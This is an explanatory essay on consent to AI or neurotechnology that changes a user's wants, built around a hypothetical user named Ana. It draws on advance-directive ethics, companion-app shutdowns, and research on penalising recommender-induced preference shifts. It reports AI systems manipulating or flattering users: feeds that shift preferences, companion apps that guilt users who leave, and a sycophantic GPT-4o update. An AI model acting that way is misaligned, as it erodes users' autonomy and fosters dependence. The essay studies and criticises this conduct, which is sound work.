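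A law could forbid a system to change anything about a user that she hasn't asked it to change. This would restrict the direction of change without choosing one for her. In the feed version of Ana's case, it would give her a claim that didn't depend on her missing salary. The law would be hard to apply in the stimulation version, because nobody knew that calm and ambition were connected. If the company had listed "possible changes in personal goals" in its terms of service, the outcome would depend on whether clicking "I agree" counts as asking.

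## Can a person consent to becoming someone with different wants?

Doctors and research ethics committees treat someone as having consented only if she is able to make the decision (capacity), knows what she is agreeing to, is not pressured into it, and is free to withdraw. Consent matters because it changes what other people may do to her. For example, a surgeon who operates without it is usually committing an assault. All four conditions are harder to meet when a treatment will alter how the person later makes decisions.

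To assess capacity, a doctor checks whether a patient can understand the facts, weigh them and reach a decision. The doctor doesn't ask whether the decision is wise or whether the patient would have made it last year. Ana would pass on both the first day and day 90, but with different wants, so assessing her capacity doesn't settle which answer the company should follow. The Dutch patient's doctors had an easier choice, since he was competent only with his stimulator off. A treatment can also affect the abilities a patient needs to make decisions, and *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* warns that people may not always understand this when they consent.

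Informed consent is difficult here because nobody can warn a patient of a risk that nobody has measured. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices and found none that had evaluated effects on patients' identity, and only nine that reported measuring quality of life before treatment. Better data might not be enough. Some people come out of psychedelic therapy with different priorities, and Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that patients cannot grasp such a change beforehand. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, thinks patients often know enough, because they know that they want to leave a bad state and that the therapy is an effective way to do it. That is a good answer for someone who has been severely depressed for years and would welcome almost any change, but it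 suits Ana less well, because she had one problem and wanted to keep much of the rest of her life.

Patients in a clinic and users of an app face different kinds of pressure. Some of the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed worried about patients who have no other treatment left, or whose own doctor is running the trial. Ana has grown fond of the system that would ask her whether she wants to continue. Several companion apps already send guilt-inducing or needy messages to users who say goodbye, so somebody else would have to ask her for the question to be fair.

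### If she declines to stop

The freedom to withdraw is supposed to make up for failures in the other conditions, because a person who finds that something is wrong can leave. Suppose that on day 90 someone independent tells Ana what has happened to her ambition and offers to end the service, and she says she would rather carry on. She may have renewed her consent, or she may want to continue only because the treatment has worked.

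Both could be true, because consent gives permission and is also evidence that a treatment suits the person. Ana's answer counts as permission, since she is competent and has now heard the facts. But it is weak evidence, like her nine out of ten, because the treatment may have produced it. Her permission also applies only from day 90 onwards. She can forgive the company for the first three months, but that wouldn't mean she had agreed to the treatment then.

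Bartenders face a small version of this problem. A customer's answer to "Another one?" means less at the fifth drink than at the first, even if he is still fit to decide. A customer who knows this about himself may say on arrival that he wants to stop at three.

The timing of the question therefore matters. An objection from Ana in the second week should count for more than her contentment in the twelfth, but if she doesn't object that early, there may not be much to object to yet.

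Pausing the change and then asking the person whether she wants it back helps only if the effect wears off quickly, and Tess's new idea of herself outlasted her first course of Prozac. Her answer can also mislead, because someone who feels wretched without something she has got used to may ask for it back whether or not it was good for her.

Even if a system asks before each step, the steps can add up to a change the person would have refused at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's ambition starts at nine out of ten and falls by one point every two weeks. On the first day she would accept nothing below seven, but at each check she accepts losing one more point from her current level. After twelve weeks she is at three. Checking against her first-day limit would have stopped the system before the third step. Renewed consent therefore needs a fixed point of comparison that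 the person chooses before the change begins.

### Margo's directive

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about how far a person's earlier decisions should bind her later. Much of the argument concerns *advance directives*, instructions people leave for their care in case they can no longer decide. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the best-known case. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. He asked whether her doctors should let her die if she then became dangerously ill.

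Dworkin thought that respecting the autonomy of someone with dementia required following the wishes she had expressed before she became demented. He explained why in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which begins by asking why anyone should respect choices that seem bad for the chooser. One answer is that people generally know their own interests best. But people also have a right to act against what they believe to be their interests, as many smokers do, so Dworkin preferred the answer that autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values. Someone who says how she wants to be treated if she becomes demented is shaping her life in this way, and Dworkin called her right to have that decision respected *precedent autonomy*.

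Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he begs, Dworkin would give him the blood because he has changed his mind, even if everyone were sure he would be appalled the next day. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. On this view, an earlier decision stands unless the person changed his mind while competent. Dworkin admitted that this had "austere consequences", and that there might be humane reasons to treat a demented patient who pleads to live, but he insisted that those reasons would override the patient's autonomy.

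Dworkin also denied that Margo's happiness made living in her interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between *experiential* interests, such as enjoying music, and *critical* interests, which are interests in the things one values coming about. A sailor can have a critical interest in the survival of his wooden boat even after his death. By the same reasoning, Margo could still have an interest in avoiding a life she had thought degrading, even though she no longer understood why.

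The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She had argued in earlier work that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added that people are poor judges of lives they haven't lived. They tend to overestimate how much illness or injury would harm their wellbeing, and many adapt better than they expected.

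Others have sought a middle position. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as their families, even if they need help to act on those values, and that their present values should then guide their care. Carter goes further and would ask in every case what the patient authentically prefers, given both her settled dispositions now and her past decisions, which for Margo means treatment. Carter was once sure that life would be incomplete without a music career, and later dropped the idea without losing authenticity.

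Neither Dworkin nor Dresser gives the earlier Ana much support. Dresser attends to present interests, and the later Ana is doing well. Dworkin lets earlier values govern only someone who has lost the capacity to run her own life, and Ana hasn't. He does suggest that choices "radically discontinuous" with a person's earlier values are "perhaps" a sign of lost capacity, but a strict version of that rule would make every religious convert incompetent. To favour the earlier Ana, Dworkin would have to hold that her change of mind wasn't her own doing, because the system had brought it about. Carter allows something similar in noting that values voiced under a powerful hallucinogen would not seem authentic, but Ana's change isn't temporary in that way.

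Some of the argument carries over. Dworkin requires a past decision that anticipated the circumstances, not a guess based on the patient's character. Ana made no such decision about her ambition, so a company couldn't claim she had authorized restoring it. Dresser's point about prediction also applies, since a woman who loves her career may imagine life without ambition as bleaker than it would be. She should hear from people who live that way before she sets her limits.

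Ana's case differs from dementia, which takes away the chance to ask the patient again and which nobody designs or earns money from. Ana can answer questions at every stage, and the company benefits if she answers in a certain way, which is a good reason not to let it interpret her instructions.

### Instructing others to ignore a refusal

Psychiatric patients who expect to change their minds when they become ill, and don't want others to go along with it, can write a *self-binding directive*. Someone in a manic episode, for example, may spend her savings, refuse a hospital bed and regret both a month later. In a directive written while she is well, she consents in advance to admission and treatment, even if she refuses them at the time. This is also called a Ulysses contract, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song and survive. *Opportunities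 and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that a member of the treatment team also signs the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

Few countries have laws on self-binding directives, though the Netherlands has had one since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the law in Germany and in England and Wales, neither of which had specific provisions at the time. English researchers had proposed a workaround, in which a patient uses an advance directive to request an assessment for compulsory admission when she shows certain symptoms. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025), a German patient can refuse treatment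 in advance and doctors must comply, even if a court has committed her to hospital, but she can't require them to treat her later against her will under conditions she has set.

The Dutch safeguards are the most detailed. The last column of the table suggests what each might look like for someone in Ana's position.

| Dutch rule | What it guards against | A counterpart for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor who isn't treating the patient checks her capacity when she writes the directive | A directive written while she is already unwell | Someone outside the company talks to her before the first session |
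| The directive states the circumstances, the treatment and its maximum length | Open-ended power for clinicians | She lists what must not change and how long the calming may last |
| It is valid for a fixed period | Outdated wishes | It lapses unless she renews it |
| A judge must authorise compulsory treatment, after a second psychiatrist's review | Use of the directive when she can still decide | An outsider judges whether she has reached her limit |
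| Revoking it takes the same steps as writing it | Cancelling it on impulse | She can cancel it, but only after talking to the outsider |

These protections have drawbacks. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks, and by then a manic patient may have done the damage she feared. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe a law that many practitioners find too complex to work with. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, found that few people had completed a directive and that clinicians rarely provided compulsory care on the basis of one.

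Many of the people who might use these directives support them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 932 people with the condition, mostly in the UK. Of these, 77% said that others should respect a care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness, and 10% said they should not. Among the 565 people who gave usable written reasons, 89% of those in favour said that illness distorted their thinking, and far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. About a third of the 565 had been detained in hospital against their will, so many knew from experience what they were asking for.

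Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, half had practical worries, for example that a plan might be out of date. Four in ten said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and didn't expect to convince a psychiatrist of this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". The survey went to a charity's mailing list and only about 6% completed it, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with bipolar disorder. Scholten and colleagues list further objections, including that relatives or clinicians may pressure the patient while she is writing the directive, and that it is hard to tell when she has lost capacity. They suggest involving a trusted person or a neutral one, such as a peer support worker.

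The respondents' main argument wouldn't apply to Ana. They had been ill before, knew both states, and expected to recover and judge the treatment with a clear head. Ana has never been through this change, may never change back, and will be competent throughout. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* rejects such contracts for a group of patients who would probably still be legally competent when someone enforced the contract. If that is right for patients in a crisis, it is hard to justify holding Ana, who is calm and healthy, to the ambitions she had in January.

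A more modest directive would avoid most of this objection. Ana could instruct the company to stop calming her if she lost interest in the promotion, even if she then asked it to continue. Nobody would have to treat her by force, because the company would only be withholding a service, much as the Russian nobleman's wife only had to withhold her consent. Ana could still complain or find another company afterward. The directive would bind her less tightly than Ulysses' ropes bound him, but it would give her some time without the system and a reason to think about why she had asked for that time.

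### Agreeing to a process

A directive covers one event that the person can foresee, but a closed-loop system keeps adjusting. A researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed said it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Asking for consent to each adjustment would be impossible with a brain implant and unbearable with a chatbot.

People often give standing permission for things they can't supervise. Someone who hands her savings to a fund manager agrees to a strategy and a level of risk without approving every trade. She reads the statements and moves her money if she is unhappy. This works because the manager's trades don't usually change how much she cares about money. Giving an AI permission to do "whatever keeps me calm" is riskier, since it leaves the company that runs the AI to decide what else she may lose.

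A person could still consent to a continuing process if the permission had limits. It could set a maximum level of calm and list commitments that the system must leave alone. An assistant can't measure ambition directly, but Ana could name signs for someone to check, such as whether she has sent in her application. The permission should also expire unless she renews it, rather than renewing automatically as most subscriptions do, because the product may make her less inclined to cancel. Muñoz and colleagues also recommend that patients and clinicians agree early on when a clinician may step in, and that patients consider naming someone close to them who can help adjust the settings.

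She should also have to agree again if the company changes the system. People who agreed to use ChatGPT, for example, had hardly consented to the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. *From trade-offs to translation*, a 2026 roadmap for neurotechnology, concludes that one-time consent is not enough for systems that keep evolving after release, and that users and clinicians must be able to audit them and intervene.

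Too many requests for consent would defeat the purpose, because people would start agreeing without reading, as they often do with cookie notices. A proper conversation every month or two that reviews the first-day record would probably protect Ana better than a daily pop-up.

### When the provider withdraws

Sometimes the user wants to continue and the provider stops. *Consent in flux* discusses Patient R, whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures. The company that made it ran out of money, and she lost the device against her will. She said she had lost a part of herself "that could never be replaced".

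Participants in such trials often agree before surgery that doctors will remove the device at the end. *Consent in flux* argues that this agreement can be valid when they sign it and still not settle whether the device should be removed later. By then they know what living with the device is like, they may depend on it, and it may have become part of how they act. The paper proposes asking them again at intervals, continuing ethical review for as long as they have the implant, and treating withdrawal from a study as a separate decision from removal of the device. China approved an invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use in March 2026, so the issue will affect more people.

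Patient R's later wishes deserve more weight than Ana's because Patient R presumably wanted protection from seizures all along, and experience taught her how much the implant helped. If someone had told her this before the operation, she would probably have agreed that she would want to keep it. On the first day, Ana would have been horrified to learn that she would stop wanting the promotion. In many real cases, a person will both learn something and come to want something different.

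Users of companion apps have had milder versions of Patient R's experience. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app, and many users complained that their companions had suddenly become cold. Some weeks later the company let existing users go back to the earlier version. Another app, Soulmate, shut down that September. Users also protested in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying users.

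A company whose product has been built or trained to hold people's attachment has some responsibility, beyond its contract, for how the relationship ends, though not a duty to run the product forever. It has helped to create the need that it later stops meeting, and has usually earned money from that need. Regulars are also sad when a café closes, but a café doesn't study each of them and adjust itself to make leaving harder.

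Before users become attached, they should know that the service may change or close, and a company that can't promise to last should be slower to encourage dependence. If the service is going to end, users need notice and time to prepare. Leuenberger observes that losing the meaning of one's feelings or traits is harder to deal with when it happens suddenly and without preparation, and the same is probably true of losing a companion. A simpler substitute can also help. One team in the study by Muñoz and colleagues planned to give participants a rechargeable stimulator without sensing, which would continue ordinary stimulation for about nine years. Replika did something similar for its users by returning to an older version.

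Users' protests don't prove that a product was good for them. A regulator might have to shut down an AI companion that manipulates people, and the most dependent users would probably object the loudest. They would still need gradual withdrawal and support, as patients do when a doctor takes them off a harmful drug they depend on.

If the company running Ana's system closed, her anxiety might return after the promotion had gone to someone else. She would then need to know what the system had changed, and she might not clearly remember what she used to want. The company should at least give her its record of those changes, along with what she said on the first day, in a form she could take to a friend or therapist.

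## What could such a system be built to aim at instead?

The record of Ana's first day would be more useful while the system was still running, because its developers could include what she said in its target. Some researchers have tried to remove the system's reward for changing people. Others accept that a useful system will change its users, and set conditions on how it may do so.

### Taking away the reward

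*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that gives no credit for gains from changing the person's preferences.

Designers first decide which parts of the situation are *delicate*, meaning that deliberate action could easily do harm there and a good reward is hard to write down. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designers then estimate how the delicate part would have developed if the system had taken some default action, and score its actual choice as if the delicate part had developed that way. Ordinary training gives action *a* the score U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the delicate part as that action leaves it. The path-specific score is U(a, Z₀), where Z₀ is the delicate part as the default action would have left it. Talking Ana out of her ambition would then earn a two instead of a nine, because it would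 be scored as if she still wanted the promotion.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A shortcut earns 10, but someone is standing in it, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training favours pushing. Under the path-specific objective, designers score every plan as though the person were still blocking the shortcut. Pushing them then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the shortcut. Farquhar and his co-authors usually want this flexibility, but it would be a drawback for Ana. If her ambition faded as a side effect of the calm, the system could start planning for a woman without ambition, and its objective would not count that as a loss.

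Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific training on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. The training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and it didn't make the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations changed the users somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics. The method therefore keeps people safe only if their preferences are unlikely to go wrong as a side effect of ordinary behaviour, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

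Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they counted all of Ana's dispositions as delicate, the system would get no credit for calming her, which is what she asked for. They would instead have to credit the system for changes in her mood but not in her ambition, so they would need to know how much each had contributed to her rating.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalized recommenders for changing users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what a feed had shown its users and what the users had chosen, so that designers could predict how a new feed would change people before releasing it. They compared the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which they had some reason to trust. One was no change at all. The other was how preferences would develop if the feed picked items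 at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

In training, the feed's score gave equal weight to how engaging its items were to three versions of the user: as the feed had changed her, as she was at the start, and as she would have been with a random feed. Items that appealed only to the changed user therefore scored badly. The table shows the results for feeds trained to plan ahead.

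| Whose preferences judge the items | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user as the feed has changed her | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

With ordinary training, the feed ended up showing people content that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, but engagement fell by about 30%. The paper describes that drop as slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising. The penalty still helped when the researchers trained the feed on their model of users, as a real company would have to, instead of directly on the simulated users.

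The researchers made those simulated users easy to exploit by design, since some preferences were more rewarding for the system to satisfy than others. Choosing a baseline is also harder outside a feed, because a company could build a random feed but coaching has no random equivalent. And because the penalty depends only on how far preferences move from the trusted ones, it would count against a coach who helped Ana see that she had never really wanted the job. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, and they warn that using a person's initial preferences as the only standard would lead to lock-in.

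Both papers tested their methods only in simulation. Four years later, Kanwal and Tran still listed forecasting how preferences develop, and measuring a system's influence on them, as problems for future research.

### Allowing influence under conditions

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve a person's wellbeing over time, but only in ways that meet five conditions. They write four of these as mathematical limits and leave the fifth as a principle. The table applies the conditions to Ana.

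| Condition | What someone would have to measure | Ana after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values | Probably passes, since her ambition no longer costs her sleep |
| Reflective endorsement | How much she wishes, at the end, that things had gone differently | Passes, since she is content |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences have moved from where a comparison system would have left them, at each step and in total | Fails if the limits are strict and the measure includes ambition |
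| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences, which must not grow | Passes with an honest coach, but may fail if a rigged feed misleads her about people who quit |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How many options she keeps while the system is unsure what she wants | Fails if she let the application deadline pass |

Inner coherence could make matters worse in her case. A system can reduce the conflict between two wishes by weakening one of them, and her ambition may be easier to weaken than her need for sleep. The endorsement condition relies on the person as she is at the end, so it has the same weakness as her nine out of ten. Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence, but Kanwal and Tran leave its most important details open, including the size of the limits and the choice of comparison.

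Kanwal and Tran usefully suggest that the comparison needn't always be with a system that does nothing. A teaching system could be compared with a human tutor. By the same logic, developers could compare Ana's assistant with a good therapist, who might also change how she felt about work but would probably notice and raise it with her. This would permit more change than a no-influence baseline and give a critic a definite standard to argue about. Kanwal and Tran also think that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An assistant that only books trains would need to meet few of the conditions, while one that talks to someone every evening would need to meet most of them. They have not tested any of the conditions on people.

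The 2025 paper by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues on *socioaffective alignment* is less formal and focuses on the relationship between a person and an AI. It suggests that developers ask whether the relationship supports basic psychological needs, which psychologists commonly list as competence, autonomy and connection with other people. It also describes conflicts within one person, such as those between comfort now and wellbeing later, or between an AI's company and human company.

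This target would detect a lack of benefit that approval misses. In the companionship trial that Kirk later led, a developer who measured only demand would have seen a success, even though the trial found no benefit to wellbeing. But researchers usually measure these needs with questionnaires, and Ana could report plenty of autonomy even after losing an ambition she had meant to keep.

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes the most ambitious target. It compares current safety work to psychology when the field mainly studied illness. On this view, avoiding harm is necessary, but a system can avoid every listed harm and still do little to help anyone live well. The paper therefore argues that developers should aim at flourishing, which researchers measure through factors such as health, life satisfaction, purpose, character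 and close relationships.

The obvious objection is that whoever defines flourishing gets to choose how other people should live. The paper warns that designers could build in hidden values, push users towards them and call the result benevolent. It argues that the user, or her community, should decide what the system is for. A person could authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals, which the paper calls "consented guidance", while somebody else could choose one that simply follows instructions. The paper distinguishes consented guidance from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce the goals.

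That is a good reply to a designer who thinks she knows best, but it works less well against gradual influence. If Ana revised her goals with her assistant every month, the promotion might drop out of her description of a good life about as fast as she stopped wanting it. Companies would also write the options and choose the default, which many people would never change.

### What developers have promised

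In an August 2025 statement on what it was optimising ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also said it looked at whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, since a good tool may save time. But people also return to things they have become attached to, so this measure would rise with dependence as well as usefulness.

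The company's more detailed promises are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the October version (OpenAI, 2025), models must never steer users to serve an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. They also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related commitment about the company's own intentions, to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't check its intentions by talking to the model.

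A rule against hidden agendas would cover a model that set out to end Ana's ambition. It applies less clearly if training merely reinforced whatever soothed her, because the model may have no agenda.

Another rule in the same version comes closer to her problem. The assistant may not form any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human relationships. Few published rules protect a desire, and this one applies even if the user is happy to lose that desire. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn the rule off. In one of the document's examples, a user says he is lonely tonight. The model should offer to talk, but it shouldn't tell him how special he is or that it wishes it could hold him.

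OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe this rule as discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The notes list further updates up to August 2026, including new guidance on relationships with teenagers, but mention no change to the rule for adults. The rule protects only one kind of desire, so it would not cover Ana's ambition.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, says that Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance, though it accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This disclosure test would catch a secretly rigged feed, but an honest coach would pass it even if Ana's ambition faded. The reflection test gives different results depending on whether Ana reflects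 before or after that change.

Published rules matter only if models follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report how OpenAI tested its own models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, with another OpenAI model grading the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. They don't discuss manipulation or emotional reliance separately, and with fewer than three conversations per clause on average, the test could show little about either.

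One outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), did cover manipulation. It tested 16 models from six developers, using language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps in the public evidence that models follow their developers' rules. Even a perfect score on short conversations would provide little evidence about Ana's case, because her coach might give an acceptable reply every evening for three months, and short tests don't measure the combined effect of those replies.

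### A procedure for Ana

Nobody has tested the following illustration, and its numbers are invented. It borrows from several of these proposals and from a part of OpenAI's Model Spec that covers actions taken on a user's behalf, such as booking a trip, rather than feelings. The model and the user must agree on what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable, when it must stop and ask, and how long the agreement lasts. The model should also prefer steps it can undo, so if someone asks it to clear out old emails, it should offer to archive them instead of deleting them. A company could require at least as much care when a model might change Ana's ambition as when it clears out her email.

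Before the first session, Ana talks to a counsellor who doesn't work for the company. "Make me calmer" has no natural end, so they replace it with the goal of sleeping seven hours on most nights, up from her current five. The counsellor then asks what she would be upset to lose. Ana names the promotion, her choir and her Sunday lunches with her sister. She rates the promotion's importance to her at nine out of ten and asks for the system to stop if that rating falls to seven. She also records a few minutes on why she wants the promotion, and the counsellor keeps the recording.

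The company scores the system on how many hours Ana sleeps, with no extra credit beyond seven, and ignores her ratings of the system. This removes the reward for flattering her. But Ana would also sleep better if she stopped caring about the job, so the system could still raise its score by weakening her ambition. Somebody therefore has to monitor her ambition separately.

Every two weeks, the counsellor asks Ana whether she still wants the promotion and whether she still thinks it is worth having, since one can be true without the other. She also checks whether Ana has started her application and asks Ana's sister whether anything seems different. The system has no access to the answers, because it could otherwise learn to influence them.

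Meanwhile it changes one thing at a time, starting with what is easiest to undo. For the first two weeks it only suggests a regular bedtime and less coffee. Then it adds a short conversation each evening to help her wind down. It leaves her beliefs about work alone unless she raises them, in which case it tells her that the conversation might affect how much she wants the job.

After two weeks, Ana sleeps five and a half hours and rates the promotion at eight. After four weeks, she sleeps six and a half hours and rates it at seven, so the system stops. She would have been happy to continue, and her rating has dropped only one point since the second week, but the counsellor compares her with her first day, not with two weeks earlier. She then spends two weeks without the system. The application is due during that time, and the counsellor encourages her to send it because she can turn the job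 down later.

Then they meet to review what happened. Ana listens to her recording and looks at the figures. If her rating has gone back up to nine and her sleep has fallen to five hours, the calming and the ambition are probably connected, and she can now choose between them knowingly, which she couldn't do in January. She might accept six hours of sleep and keep most of her drive. If she still sleeps well and her rating is still seven, the system may have changed her for longer than two weeks, or she may have thought about the job and become less keen on it. The counsellor can't tell which from the numbers, but she can ask Ana for her reasons and see whether they resemble things the system said. If Ana wants to continue, she sets new limits and gives permission for another four weeks.

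Under this procedure, Ana makes the hardest choice after six weeks, when the system has already had some effect on her. Her earlier wishes are considered but can't block that choice. Someone who thinks her first-day wishes should prevail would want a stricter rule, and would have to explain why she may not change her mind. The procedure also doesn't determine whether seven was the right place to stop. As the kidney study suggests, a fall of one or two points may mean nothing.

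This approach protects only what Ana thought to mention. If becoming calmer made her less curious or less protective of her friends, her sister might notice, but nobody would be checking for it. Asking an anxious woman every two weeks how much she wants a promotion could itself sustain her ambition or make her lose sleep.

Someone would also have to pay the counsellor. The company has little reason to do so unless customers or regulators insist, because the counsellor's job includes stopping its product while the customer is still satisfied. If users like Ana have to pay, those who can't afford it will use the system without anyone to ask them about their first day.
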